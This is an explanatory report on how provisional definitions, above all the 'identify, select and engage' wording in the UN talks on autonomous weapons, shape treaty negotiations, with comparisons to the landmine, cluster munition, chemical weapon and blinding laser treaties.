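# How early working definitions shape international AI negotiations

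## What definitions do in treaties and standards

Nearly all treaties, laws and technical standards on artificial intelligence (AI) contain a clause that defines what their rules cover. Negotiators seldom write that clause from scratch. They usually start from a working definition, a description that they adopt so that discussion can proceed and that they declare provisional and non-binding. Often a defence ministry, an international organisation or a few researchers published the wording years earlier, and they may not have had a treaty in mind. How far this early wording shapes the final rules matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because the rules usually don't cover a dangerous system that falls outside the definition.

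The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, shows how much can depend on the word "select". A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Operators can launch the Harpy without knowing where its target is. It compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a match without further human confirmation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrasts it with a missile that an operator fires at a particular radar. That missile uses its sensor only to improve its aim, so it does not select a target.

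A hypothetical modified Harpy would need a person to approve the radar it had found before it could dive. In 2019 the states that discuss such weapons at the UN in Geneva described them by their autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target". The modified munition would still find its own radars and fly its own attack, so under "or" it is an autonomous weapon. The same states' draft of December 2025 covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. If selecting means giving the final approval, a person does one of the three tasks, so under "and" the munition is not an autonomous weapon. Sari reports that some delegations worried that an operator who rubber-stamps whatever the machine proposes could take a weapon outside the definition. Others feared that looser wording would cover missiles that armies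 already use lawfully. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the September 2026 version, which keeps the "and".

### Agenda, scope and duties

A definition serves three purposes. The first is to set the agenda, which a term can do while its meaning is still vague and not yet agreed. The mandate that established the Geneva group limits its discussions to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Software that recommends targets to a commander applies no force itself, so it falls outside that subject however much it influences who is attacked. Sari cites the legal scholar Yasmin Afina, who finds the focus too narrow because other military uses of AI raise as many legal problems. Experts began meeting on LAWS in 2014, but the group only reached its first provisional consensus on what they are in August 2024.

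The second job is to set a rule's scope, meaning the systems, actors or uses it applies to. Much of the bargaining is over borderline cases. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) describes the weapons in one sentence and deals with borderline cases in three more. A weapon still counts even if a human sets the parameters of its targets, or if someone could use it without killing anyone. The last sentence leaves room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

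Under the same draft, states may not use LAWS whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter, review its legality before deployment, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time. These rules do not apply to a weapon outside the opening description, though the general laws of war still do.

In civilian AI law, too, definitions affect who bears which duties. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, yet Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, find no clear and consistent line between the two terms. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model,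 because parts of the application around the model had elicited the obscene output.

A state that expects heavy duties will want a narrow definition, and a state that wants a wide one may have to accept lighter duties to get it. In 2025, the group's chair said roughly that delegations were split over "and" because some wanted a broad description that no autonomous weapon would escape, while others wanted to keep weapons already in lawful use out of reach of any ban. Delegations in Geneva therefore speak of a "characterisation" rather than a "definition", so that nobody commits to a legal definition. They still argue over the wording because they can see that it may later trigger duties.

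### Who writes the definitions

The Geneva talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Its parties delegate the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Between sessions from 2024 to 2026, the group's chair revised a draft known as the rolling text. Most other definitions of AI come from bodies that do not deal with weapons. These include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and two standards organisations that work jointly on AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

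| Body | Who sits in it | What it produces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states; others observe | A framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons | Binds the states that join each protocol |
| GGE on LAWS | The CCW's states, with observers | Reports and draft elements of an instrument | None of its own |
| OECD | About forty mostly wealthy democracies | Recommendations, including the AI Principles of 2019 | A political commitment |
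| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, which send experts, many of them from companies | Technical standards | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; separate from the EU | Treaties, including a framework convention on AI (2024) | Binds the states that ratify |
| EU | 27 member states, with a common Commission and Parliament | Laws, including the AI Act (2024) | Applies directly in every member state, and to foreign firms that sell there |
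| AI summits | Governments, companies and others that the host invites | Declarations and company pledges | None |

Observer states can speak in the GGE but cannot block decisions. In a United Nations transcript, Nigeria speaks as an observer to support the characterisation.

A text's legal force is also a poor guide to its influence on later definitions. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with the academic literature, and found that most legal and standards definitions derive from the OECD, whose recommendations are not legally binding. A body that demands little of its members can often publish early, which gives drafters elsewhere a text to copy.

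### The consensus rule

States in the CCW adopt a text only if no participating state objects. At the five-yearly Review Conference in November 2026, this rule allowed the United States, Russia and other opponents to block a mandate for treaty negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

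*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last nights. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but JURIST reports the same result. By Thursday evening the key passages were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". That phrase came from the mandate states had given the GGE in 2023. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only then whether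 it will be binding.

Under such a rule, a state that wants to change the existing words has to persuade every other state, because a single objection is enough to keep them. Accepted text also reflects trades between delegations. The GGE worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation that reopens one phrase invites the others to take back their own concessions. There is little time to renegotiate, since UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists ten days of GGE meetings for all of 2026. Delegations also need their governments' approval for new words. Løvold heard in the corridors that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

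Chairs respond by changing as little text as they can. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the GGE's chair limited his edits for the 2026 sessions to key topics on which states had diverged the year before. Deletion is the easiest edit, since fewer people object to a missing sentence. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

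Still, the rule protects adopted texts far better than drafts, because a state can also withhold its consent from a draft phrase it dislikes. The GGE's drafts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and had restored it by December. Lock-in, where early wording persists because it has become hard to change, is therefore more likely in mandates and adopted reports than in a chair's working paper.

Other bodies make change easier, at least formally. The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, counted 156 states in favour of a 2025 resolution urging the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". EU governments, together with the Parliament, can amend most laws by a qualified majority, though the Commission normally has to propose the amendment first. In ISO, consensus means the absence of sustained opposition on important points, and national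 bodies then vote. A government that dislikes a summit declaration can decline to sign it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025.

### How early words persist

Early definitions shape negotiations most directly through the mandate. In the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), states recalled a 2023 decision to continue the work of a group they had set up in 2016. Each renewal kept the group's name, which includes the phrase "lethal autonomous weapon systems". A chair has little freedom to depart from the mandate's text. In a United Nations transcript from 2026, the group's chair tells delegations that he will "adhere strictly to the mandate as agreed" and leave what follows to the Review Conference.

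Agreed language is wording that states have already accepted in one text and so find easier to accept in the next. The December 2025 draft on AI weapons, for example, uses "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", a formula that dates back to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Precedent matters so much that delegates appeal to it even when they misremember it. In 2025, Sari notes, the delegations that wanted "and" between the weapon's functions cited the GGE's 2019 report as their authority, although the report uses "or".

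States know that working definitions can shape later rules, and they try to protect themselves. Before the GGE adopted its 2026 report, Türkiye stated for the record that it accepted the text as "a technical reference", that the elements created no new obligations, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. A United Nations transcript records this statement and the chair's reminder that the text is "a working characterization". Such disclaimers may not limit a text's influence once other states start to quote it.

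National legislatures provide a third route when they copy international definitions. Copying saves drafters work and helps firms that trade across borders, but it also reproduces any faults in the original. Sun and colleagues credit the spread of the OECD's wording with some international harmonisation, but they also find that it spread the confusion between models and systems. Once twenty countries have put the same definition in their statutes, correcting the original does not change those statutes.

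Laws can also refer to a technical standard instead of spelling out the detail. In the EU, a firm that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The committee that defined the standard's terms therefore gains influence over a law it did not pass. World Trade Organization rules also give standards committees influence, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on any relevant international standards.

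The last route is commercial. Companies sort their products, write contracts and train staff around a definition, and a new one would make them redo some of that work. Economists describe a similar effect with keyboards and railway gauges. For AI definitions, the effect is plausible but largely unmeasured. Weapons offer a partial parallel, since states have a reason to defend definitions that exclude weapons they already own. At the GGE's first session of 2026, some delegations resisted wording that might cover existing homing missiles.

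### Telling lock-in from mere survival

A phrase may have lasted because it was good or because nobody cared enough to replace it. Four questions help tell these cases apart.

- Who published first? The answer has to be a dated text, and one that later negotiators demonstrably used. Two bodies can arrive at similar words independently.
- How much of the wording survived? A name may persist while the content under it changes completely, or the reverse.
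- Were rivals available? If no one had offered another definition, the first one won by default.
- Did anyone try to change it and fail? This is the most telling of the four, above all when many parties wanted the change and the cost of reopening the text stopped them.

Lock-in means that the old words themselves have become hard to change, but an attempt to change them can fail for other reasons. In November 2026 a majority wanted "negotiate" but did not get it, because two powerful states opposed a treaty. This was a veto rather than lock-in, since the old verbs from 2023 were dropped too.

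How hard a definition is to change doesn't determine whether it is safe, so safety needs a separate test. One way to test it is to check which dangerous systems the definition leaves out. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to reports that link military AI, a broader category than autonomous weapons, to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. Even a well-drafted definition of an autonomous weapon will not cover that AI where it only recommends targets.

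A definition's effect also depends on the duties attached to the systems it covers. A wide definition followed by "should" may protect fewer people than a narrow one followed by "must". Even "must" may add no new duties. Türkiye, for example, read the word in the 2026 text as restating obligations that states already had.

Whether the early wording brought agreement sooner is the hardest part to judge, since nobody can rerun the talks without it. A shared draft does seem to attract support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Nearly 130 countries then agreed on the text, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible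 treaty. Eleven weeks later the Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations. Russia and the United States had not blocked the characterisation in September, so the lack of an agreed description was no longer the obstacle by November.

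## Copied text and late definitions in earlier treaties

AI negotiations are too recent to show whether the first published definition is usually the one adopted. Older treaties offer more evidence, and the most exact measurements come from trade agreements, because governments have signed hundreds of them on similar subjects. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig 2015) examines 211 bilateral trade agreements from 1954 to 2009. It uses software to compare each agreement with earlier ones, 22,351 pairs in all, and measure how much of its text appears in matching runs of at least five words. The study excludes opening and closing sentences and most annexes so that dates and tariff tables don't distort the result.

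On average, an agreement shared 58% of its text with its closest predecessor. The median was 69%, and the most common result was between 85% and 89%. Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova are 99% the same. When the software counted only whole matching sentences, the average overlap fell by about 10%. Sometimes a reader can spot the copying without software. Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru contains a "Schedule of Colombia", apparently pasted from the agreement Canada signed with Colombia a week later.

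Nearly all of the heaviest copying was from a treaty that one of the two parties had already signed. Allee and Elsig could not tell whether that party was imposing its terms, saving effort or benefiting from having a text ready. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) reprints the abstract of their later article, which mentions both power and convenience. Copying was most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own text and among powerful states that wanted to spread their rules.

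Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, tested these explanations on the labour and environmental clauses of 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009. They split each clause into overlapping five-word sequences and counted how often each sequence occurred. If A and B are the lists of counts for two clauses, their similarity is

Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

The score is 0 when the clauses share no sequence and 1 when they are identical. Peacock and colleagues treated a score of 0.50 or more as shared boilerplate. About 5% of the possible pairs of labour clauses met that threshold, and about 1% of the environmental pairs. If two agreements had no member in common, the odds of a match were roughly 80% lower for labour clauses and 88% lower for environmental ones. The presence of rich states made no consistent difference. Efficiency therefore explains this copying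 better than power does. However, many of these clauses are vague and hard to enforce, so a powerful state may not care much how they are worded.

Both studies suggest that text spreads among treaties that share a member, but neither shows that the copied words mattered most. Negotiators can accept nine-tenths of a draft and dispute one word, and the software will still report a near-copy.

### First offers in price experiments

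Psychologists have studied a different advantage of going first, the anchoring effect, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect of numerical anchors at g = 0.825, which means that the averages of the two groups compared differ by 0.825 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

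*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three bargaining experiments in which whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on information that contradicted the offer.

Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 374 such effects from 90 studies. Negotiators who went first did better by g = 0.42, but after corrections for publication bias the estimates ranged from −0.13 to 0.32, so going first may by itself bring almost no benefit. An ambitious first offer beat a moderate one by g = 1.14, and this advantage shrank under correction but stayed positive. Ambitious offers also produced more deadlocks (g = −0.42) and left counterparts less satisfied (g = −0.40). In the paper's two experiments, with 2,121 participants, anger explained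 more of the expected deadlock than any other mechanism measured.

These numbers may not apply to a treaty among 128 states. All but eight of the 374 effects came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and nearly all came from one-off encounters. Treaty negotiators also can't choose a midpoint between "designed" and "primarily designed", as two people haggling over a factory can between two prices. Treaties also contain many issues, and first offers affected the deal less when negotiators had three or more issues to settle (g = 0.71) than when they had one (g = 1.17).

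Diplomats also differ from the usual participants in negotiation experiments. They arrive with written instructions, and their ministries have had months to prepare the contrary case. Roughly this kind of preparation removed the advantage of making the first offer in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiment. Across nineteen older results from simulated negotiations, the correlation between the anchor and the final outcome was about 0.50. It was 0.38 when negotiators knew something about the other side's position, and 0.37 among people with relevant professional experience.

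Deadlock also has different consequences in treaty negotiations. A buyer and seller who fail to agree usually both lose a deal they wanted, whereas a state that blocks a weapons treaty keeps its weapons, which may have been its aim. The experiments therefore support the modest expectation that a first draft steers attention. If early wording persists for years, the difficulty of reopening it is a more likely cause than anchoring.

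### Landmines and the word "primarily"

The CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A government could read "primarily" as exempting any munition with another main purpose, such as a device scattered over a runway to keep repair vehicles away, even if it also exploded under a person's foot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected to the word, but it stayed in the definition.

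Germany and several other states declared that "primarily" had the narrower purpose of making clear that an anti-vehicle mine did not become an anti-personnel mine just because it had an anti-handling device. Many anti-vehicle mines carry such a device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it.

The 1996 protocol restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. Later that year Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, in what became known as the Ottawa process. Only states that had endorsed the goal of a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part but declined to sign when it did not get the exceptions it had asked for, which covered Korea and the anti-personnel mines packed with its anti-tank mines.

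The treaty that came out of these talks in 1997 leaves out "primarily" and deals with anti-handling devices in a separate sentence, which follows the earlier declarations almost word for word. The drafters closed the wider loophole by directly addressing the legitimate concern behind the word.

The rest of the definition survived. On Peacock and colleagues' formula, the 1996 definition and the opening sentence of the 1997 one score about 0.82, far above the threshold for boilerplate. A researcher studying text reuse would be right to count this as copying, and a campaigner would be right to count it as a victory over the old text. Anyone who claims that early wording "won" therefore has to specify which words.

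The change of forum was only part of the reason "primarily" was dropped, since the Ottawa process also had a different membership, a shared goal and a mass campaign behind it. But under the CCW's consensus rule, any state that relied on the word could have blocked its removal, while in Ottawa such a state could be outvoted or choose not to take part. The new definition has lasted. When Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 that they might need these mines again, they left the treaty rather than ask its other members to change the definition.

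### Cluster munitions: a definition left blank

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, many of which may fail to explode at first and then kill people for years afterward. In November 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, and Norway pursued the issue outside the CCW. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states promised to prohibit "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They did not say which munitions those were, so each government could sign believing that its own stock was acceptable.

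The definition of a cluster munition stayed open almost until the end of the negotiations. The draft that went to the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, covered any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, and it left the main exclusion blank. The definition was broad, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon it covered had to argue for an exception.

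Some exceptions were easy to agree. The treaty leaves out munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar), those built only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. The blank was harder to fill. The conference agreed to exclude a weapon only if it meets five conditions at once:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
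- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not go off;
- each also has an electronic feature that disables it, for instance when a battery runs down.

The limits on number and weight rule out the small bomblets that blanket an area. The requirement for a single target rules out weapons that scatter explosives without aiming them. The two electronic features are meant to make duds less dangerous. Germany's SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two sensor-guided submunitions, meets these requirements, but the American CBU-97, a bomb that releases forty sensor-guided warheads, does not. Oddly, the treaty allows a submunition partly because it finds its own target, the feature that troubles many states in the autonomous weapons talks.

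Delaying the definition gave negotiators time to consider new evidence. Several governments had hoped to exempt bomblets with self-destruct fuses or low failure rates. The standard example was the M85, whose makers claimed that very few failed. Field researchers then examined southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in 2006, and found that around one in ten had not exploded. This suggested that failure rates measured on a test range were a poor basis for an exemption. If negotiators had settled the definition in 2006, it might well have included such an exemption.

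The Dublin text later became an obstacle to weaker wording. The United States and other military powers outside the treaty backed a separate CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the protocol failed in November 2011 when many members of the 2008 treaty refused to accept a lower standard than the Dublin definition.

### Chemical weapons: a definition by purpose

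The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon by what its owner intends to do with it, so the definition doesn't go out of date when someone makes a new chemical, as a list of banned chemicals would. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All toxic chemicals, and the ingredients used to make them, count as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a purpose that the treaty permits and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

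The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A water company can lawfully store tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when an army loads it into a barrel bomb. The quantity test matters because intentions are hard to see. A laboratory that claims to study antidotes needs only grams of a nerve agent, so a warehouse full of it would show that the claim is false.

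The treaty's lists, called schedules, specify which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection, but they do not define a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, yet the general definition already covered them. Members added the Novichok families to the schedules in 2019, which extended inspections to them without changing the definition.

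Under this approach, states argue instead about what the list of permitted purposes covers. Law enforcement was a permitted purpose, so states disputed for years whether police could use aerosols that act on the central nervous system. In 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that such use was inconsistent with that purpose.

The chemical treaty also shows that consensus does not always produce narrow definitions. Its negotiators worked by consensus in Geneva, and they had a model in the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, whose prohibition also depends on purposes, types and quantities. A wide definition was acceptable partly because it left chemical companies free to continue legitimate business.

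### Blinding lasers and the campaigns that followed

The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers took the opposite course. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and did not want to give them up. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons built to blind. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting.

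The resulting protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers only the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, so it doesn't protect a soldier looking through binoculars. Blindness means irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200 with both eyes together. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what others see at 200. A separate article exempts accidental blinding by lasers with other legitimate uses.

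The narrow wording let the United States move from opposing a ban to promoting one, and it later joined, as did China and Russia. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. But lasers that dazzle people temporarily remain legal, and a government can deny that it designed a laser to blind. Few armies badly wanted the weapon, so accepting these gaps to win the major powers' support may have been reasonable.

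The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has pressed for rules on autonomous weapons since 2013, modelled much of its strategy on these earlier successes. The cases differ in ways that affect how easily states can agree on a definition.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that campaigners could show | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs, above all among civilians | No characteristic injury |
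| What identifies the weapon | A laser built to blind | A device that a person sets off | A function that many weapons can have |
| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Harm to civilians and soldiers alike | Machines cannot make the judgements that the law requires |
| How campaigners worked | ICRC expert meetings and quiet persuasion | A mass movement of over a thousand organisations | Mostly online, with experts and open letters |
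| Where states negotiated | Inside the CCW | Outside it, after the CCW fell short | Mainly inside the CCW |

Disarmament scholars who compared the three campaigns around 2020 concluded that the old model suited autonomous weapons poorly. An observer may be unable to tell an autonomous weapon from a remotely piloted one, and better technology might allow some autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. The term "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call regulation premature. The scholars recommended arguing from human dignity and calling for a duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also wanted campaigners to stay in the CCW and challenge its consensus rule.

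The advice on substance looks stronger than the advice on procedure. A duty of human control would apply to a function wherever it appeared, much as the chemical treaty applies to a purpose, though states would still have to define "control". The procedural advice, to challenge the consensus rule, means confronting the states that benefit from it.

### When early wording should hold

These cases can support only rough predictions. All four weapons treaties are successes, and talks that collapse seldom leave a final definition to study.

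Early wording should last best when the same parties return to their own text and little depends on it, as in much of the trade law that Peacock and colleagues examined. It should also last when states have already adopted it by consensus and at least one of them relies on a loophole in it. This was the case with the 1996 landmine definition, which kept the word "primarily" until the talks moved to a forum where no single state could block its removal. Even after such a move, negotiators will probably keep most of the old sentence and change the few words that decide what is legal.

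A late definition can replace early wording if the early term is mainly a slogan. States committed to a treaty on "unacceptable harm" before they knew which weapons they would lose, and a deadline then forced them to decide. Leaving the definition until late depends on governments wanting the treaty enough to accept a definition they dislike. If they don't, the unsettled definition gives them a reason to prolong the talks.

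A definition based on purpose should last longest, because new inventions do not make it obsolete. It suits technologies with many innocent uses if inspectors can find evidence of intent in a measurable quantity, such as tonnes of a chemical.

The broader definitions adopted after changing the forum do not bind some of the states with the largest arsenals. China, India, Russia and the United States remain outside both the Ottawa treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, a drawback that readers would miss if they compared only the texts.

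## "Select and engage" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 19 November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Harvard published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They described these as weapons that "could select and engage targets without human intervention". Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon's definition covered any weapon system that, "once activated", could "select and engage targets" with no "further intervention" from a human operator. Selecting a target means choosing what to attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

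Human Rights Watch published its definition two days before the Pentagon. The Pentagon could hardly have copied it in that time, so the shared verbs, "select" and "engage", probably come from ordinary military language. Air-defence crews had spoken of engaging targets for decades, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey had warned since 2007 about robots that would decide for themselves whom to kill. Earlier official definitions took other approaches. A 2011 British doctrine note, for example, made autonomy depend on whether a machine understood its commander's intent.

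The Pentagon's 2012 definition covered more human-supervised weapons than Human Rights Watch's definition of the same year. It included every weapon that could select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator could override it. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous only if the supervision was so limited that it hardly mattered.

The two definitions had different consequences. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban whatever its definition covered. The Pentagon used its definition to decide which weapons needed extra approval from senior officials. Even a wide definition restricted the Pentagon little, because it exempted some weapons the definition covered, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against a sudden missile attack.

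### From Washington to Geneva

The Pentagon's version is easier to trace because "once activated" and "further" are distinctive. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used the directive's definition almost word for word in a report to the Human Rights Council. He credited both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch and called the definition widely used, though it had been public for only five months.

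When states began expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, the ICRC suggested focusing on a weapon's "critical functions". Modern weapons automate many tasks, including navigation and self-diagnosis, and most of these raise no legal or ethical concern. According to Sari, the ICRC listed the critical functions in 2014 as "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets", but a year later had reduced the list to selecting and attacking. The ICRC explained that selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Switzerland adopted this wording verbatim.

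The GGE's 2019 report separated identification from selection again and joined the three functions with "or". Most proposals over the next four years named all three but differed on the conjunction. The United States, Britain and four allies used "or" in a 2022 paper. The next year, a group including some of the same states submitted draft treaty articles that used "and" in the preamble and "or" in Article 2.

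The directive's two verbs had therefore become three before the chair began the rolling text. His draft of August 2024 covered systems that could perform all three functions or "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, the quoted phrase might have covered software that recommends targets to a commander, but it had been removed by November.

### The drafts compared

The table compares three drafts with paragraph 25 of the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026. Sari quotes the drafts of November 2024 and June 2026, the GGE on LAWS published the December 2025 draft, and EJIL: Talk! reproduces the adopted description.

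| | November 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts fit together | "integrated combination" of weapons and components | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | weapons and components "operating together" |
| Link to the functions | The parts enable the system to perform them | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
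| Functions | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "identify, select, and engage" | "identify, select, and engage" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Who does not intervene | A human user | "a human operator" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |
| Targets set in advance | No sentence on this | Setting a target's parameters does not exclude a weapon | Choosing the specific target, or group of targets, does exclude it | The group of targets must also be "specific" |

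The adopted paragraph also contains new words about loss of life, which came out of a separate dispute over the term "lethal".

An "integrated combination" could suggest a single machine, such as a drone that carries its own camera and warhead. Adding "functionally" made it clearer that the parts could be in different places as long as they worked as one weapon. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of speech-recognition transcripts, records that Russia wanted the text to cover systems whose attacking and command elements are in separate units. The United States still objected to "functionally integrated" because it wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, performs the three functions.

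On 31 August the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together". He told delegations that the new phrase meant the same thing and would be easier to translate. Britain preferred it because "functionally integrated" had no settled meaning. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was technically more precise.

Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the change matters more than the chair suggested. Under "functionally integrated", a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. "Operating together" describes a looser relationship. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon.

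In Sari's view, "capable of" widens the scope further, since a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, must review the legality of new weapons, and they might now have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari objects that nobody can tell whether states intended this breadth, though he does not call the breadth itself a flaw.

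The chair's text of 31 August accidentally dropped the verb "can", describing components "that operate together to" perform the three functions. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Ireland pointed out that this might refer to what a weapon's makers intended rather than what it could do. Russia, Britain, Pakistan and the United States also asked to restore "can", although Israel preferred "to". The adopted wording, "is capable of", makes clear that the definition concerns ability.

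China had asked that a weapon count only if it was designed primarily to kill people. The chair refused, pointing out that armies often use weapons for purposes other than those they were designed for. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. India favoured "designed to", and argued that it differs from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that states had interpreted differently. Before the GGE adopted its report, the chair stated for the record that neither a weapon's purpose nor its main function decides whether it is covered. A United Nations transcript records the statement, which may matter if a government later claims that its weapon was built for another purpose.

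The changes to the word for the human matter less. A "user" might be the commander who decides to send the weapon, while an "operator" is more naturally the person who runs it. "Human being" came from the United States, which found "human" awkward as a noun. The Pentagon had made the opposite edit in 2023, when it cut "human" from "human operator" in its revised directive. A machine still could not take the operator's place, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

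### The return of "identify"

In May 2025 the chair tried to return to two verbs. His draft covered a system "that can select and engage a target", and he explained that selecting a target already included identifying it. This was close to the Pentagon's 2012 wording and to the meaning the ICRC had given "select" in 2015. According to Sari, many delegations supported the shorter text because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate stages of targeting, and feared that the shorter text would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other systems.

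The chair's text of 3 September 2025 still used only "select" and "engage", but by 5 September "identify" was back. The ICRC had proposed the change, although ten years earlier it had treated identification as part of selection. Its proposal defined identifying a target as scanning the system's surroundings and matching a person or object against a stored profile. It also included a safeguard under which a weapon would still count as an autonomous weapon if a human had written the profile. The December draft kept the verb and the safeguard but left out the definition.

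Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the GGE's records:

- detecting that something is there;
- confirming that it is the particular target a person has already chosen;
- matching it against a profile, such as that of a type of tank;
- drawing up the profile before the weapon is launched;
- deciding that the law allows an attack on it.

A simple sensor can do the first of these tasks, and people always do the fourth, drawing up the profile. So if a rule depends on whether a machine "identifies" its target, people who use the word differently will interpret the rule differently.

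### Why three functions cover fewer weapons

Let I, S and E stand for identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. A weapon then counts as autonomous under each text if it does the following:

- 2019 report: I or S or E
- November 2024 draft: (I or S) and E
- May 2025 draft: S and E, with identifying treated as part of selecting
- December 2025 draft and after: I and S and E

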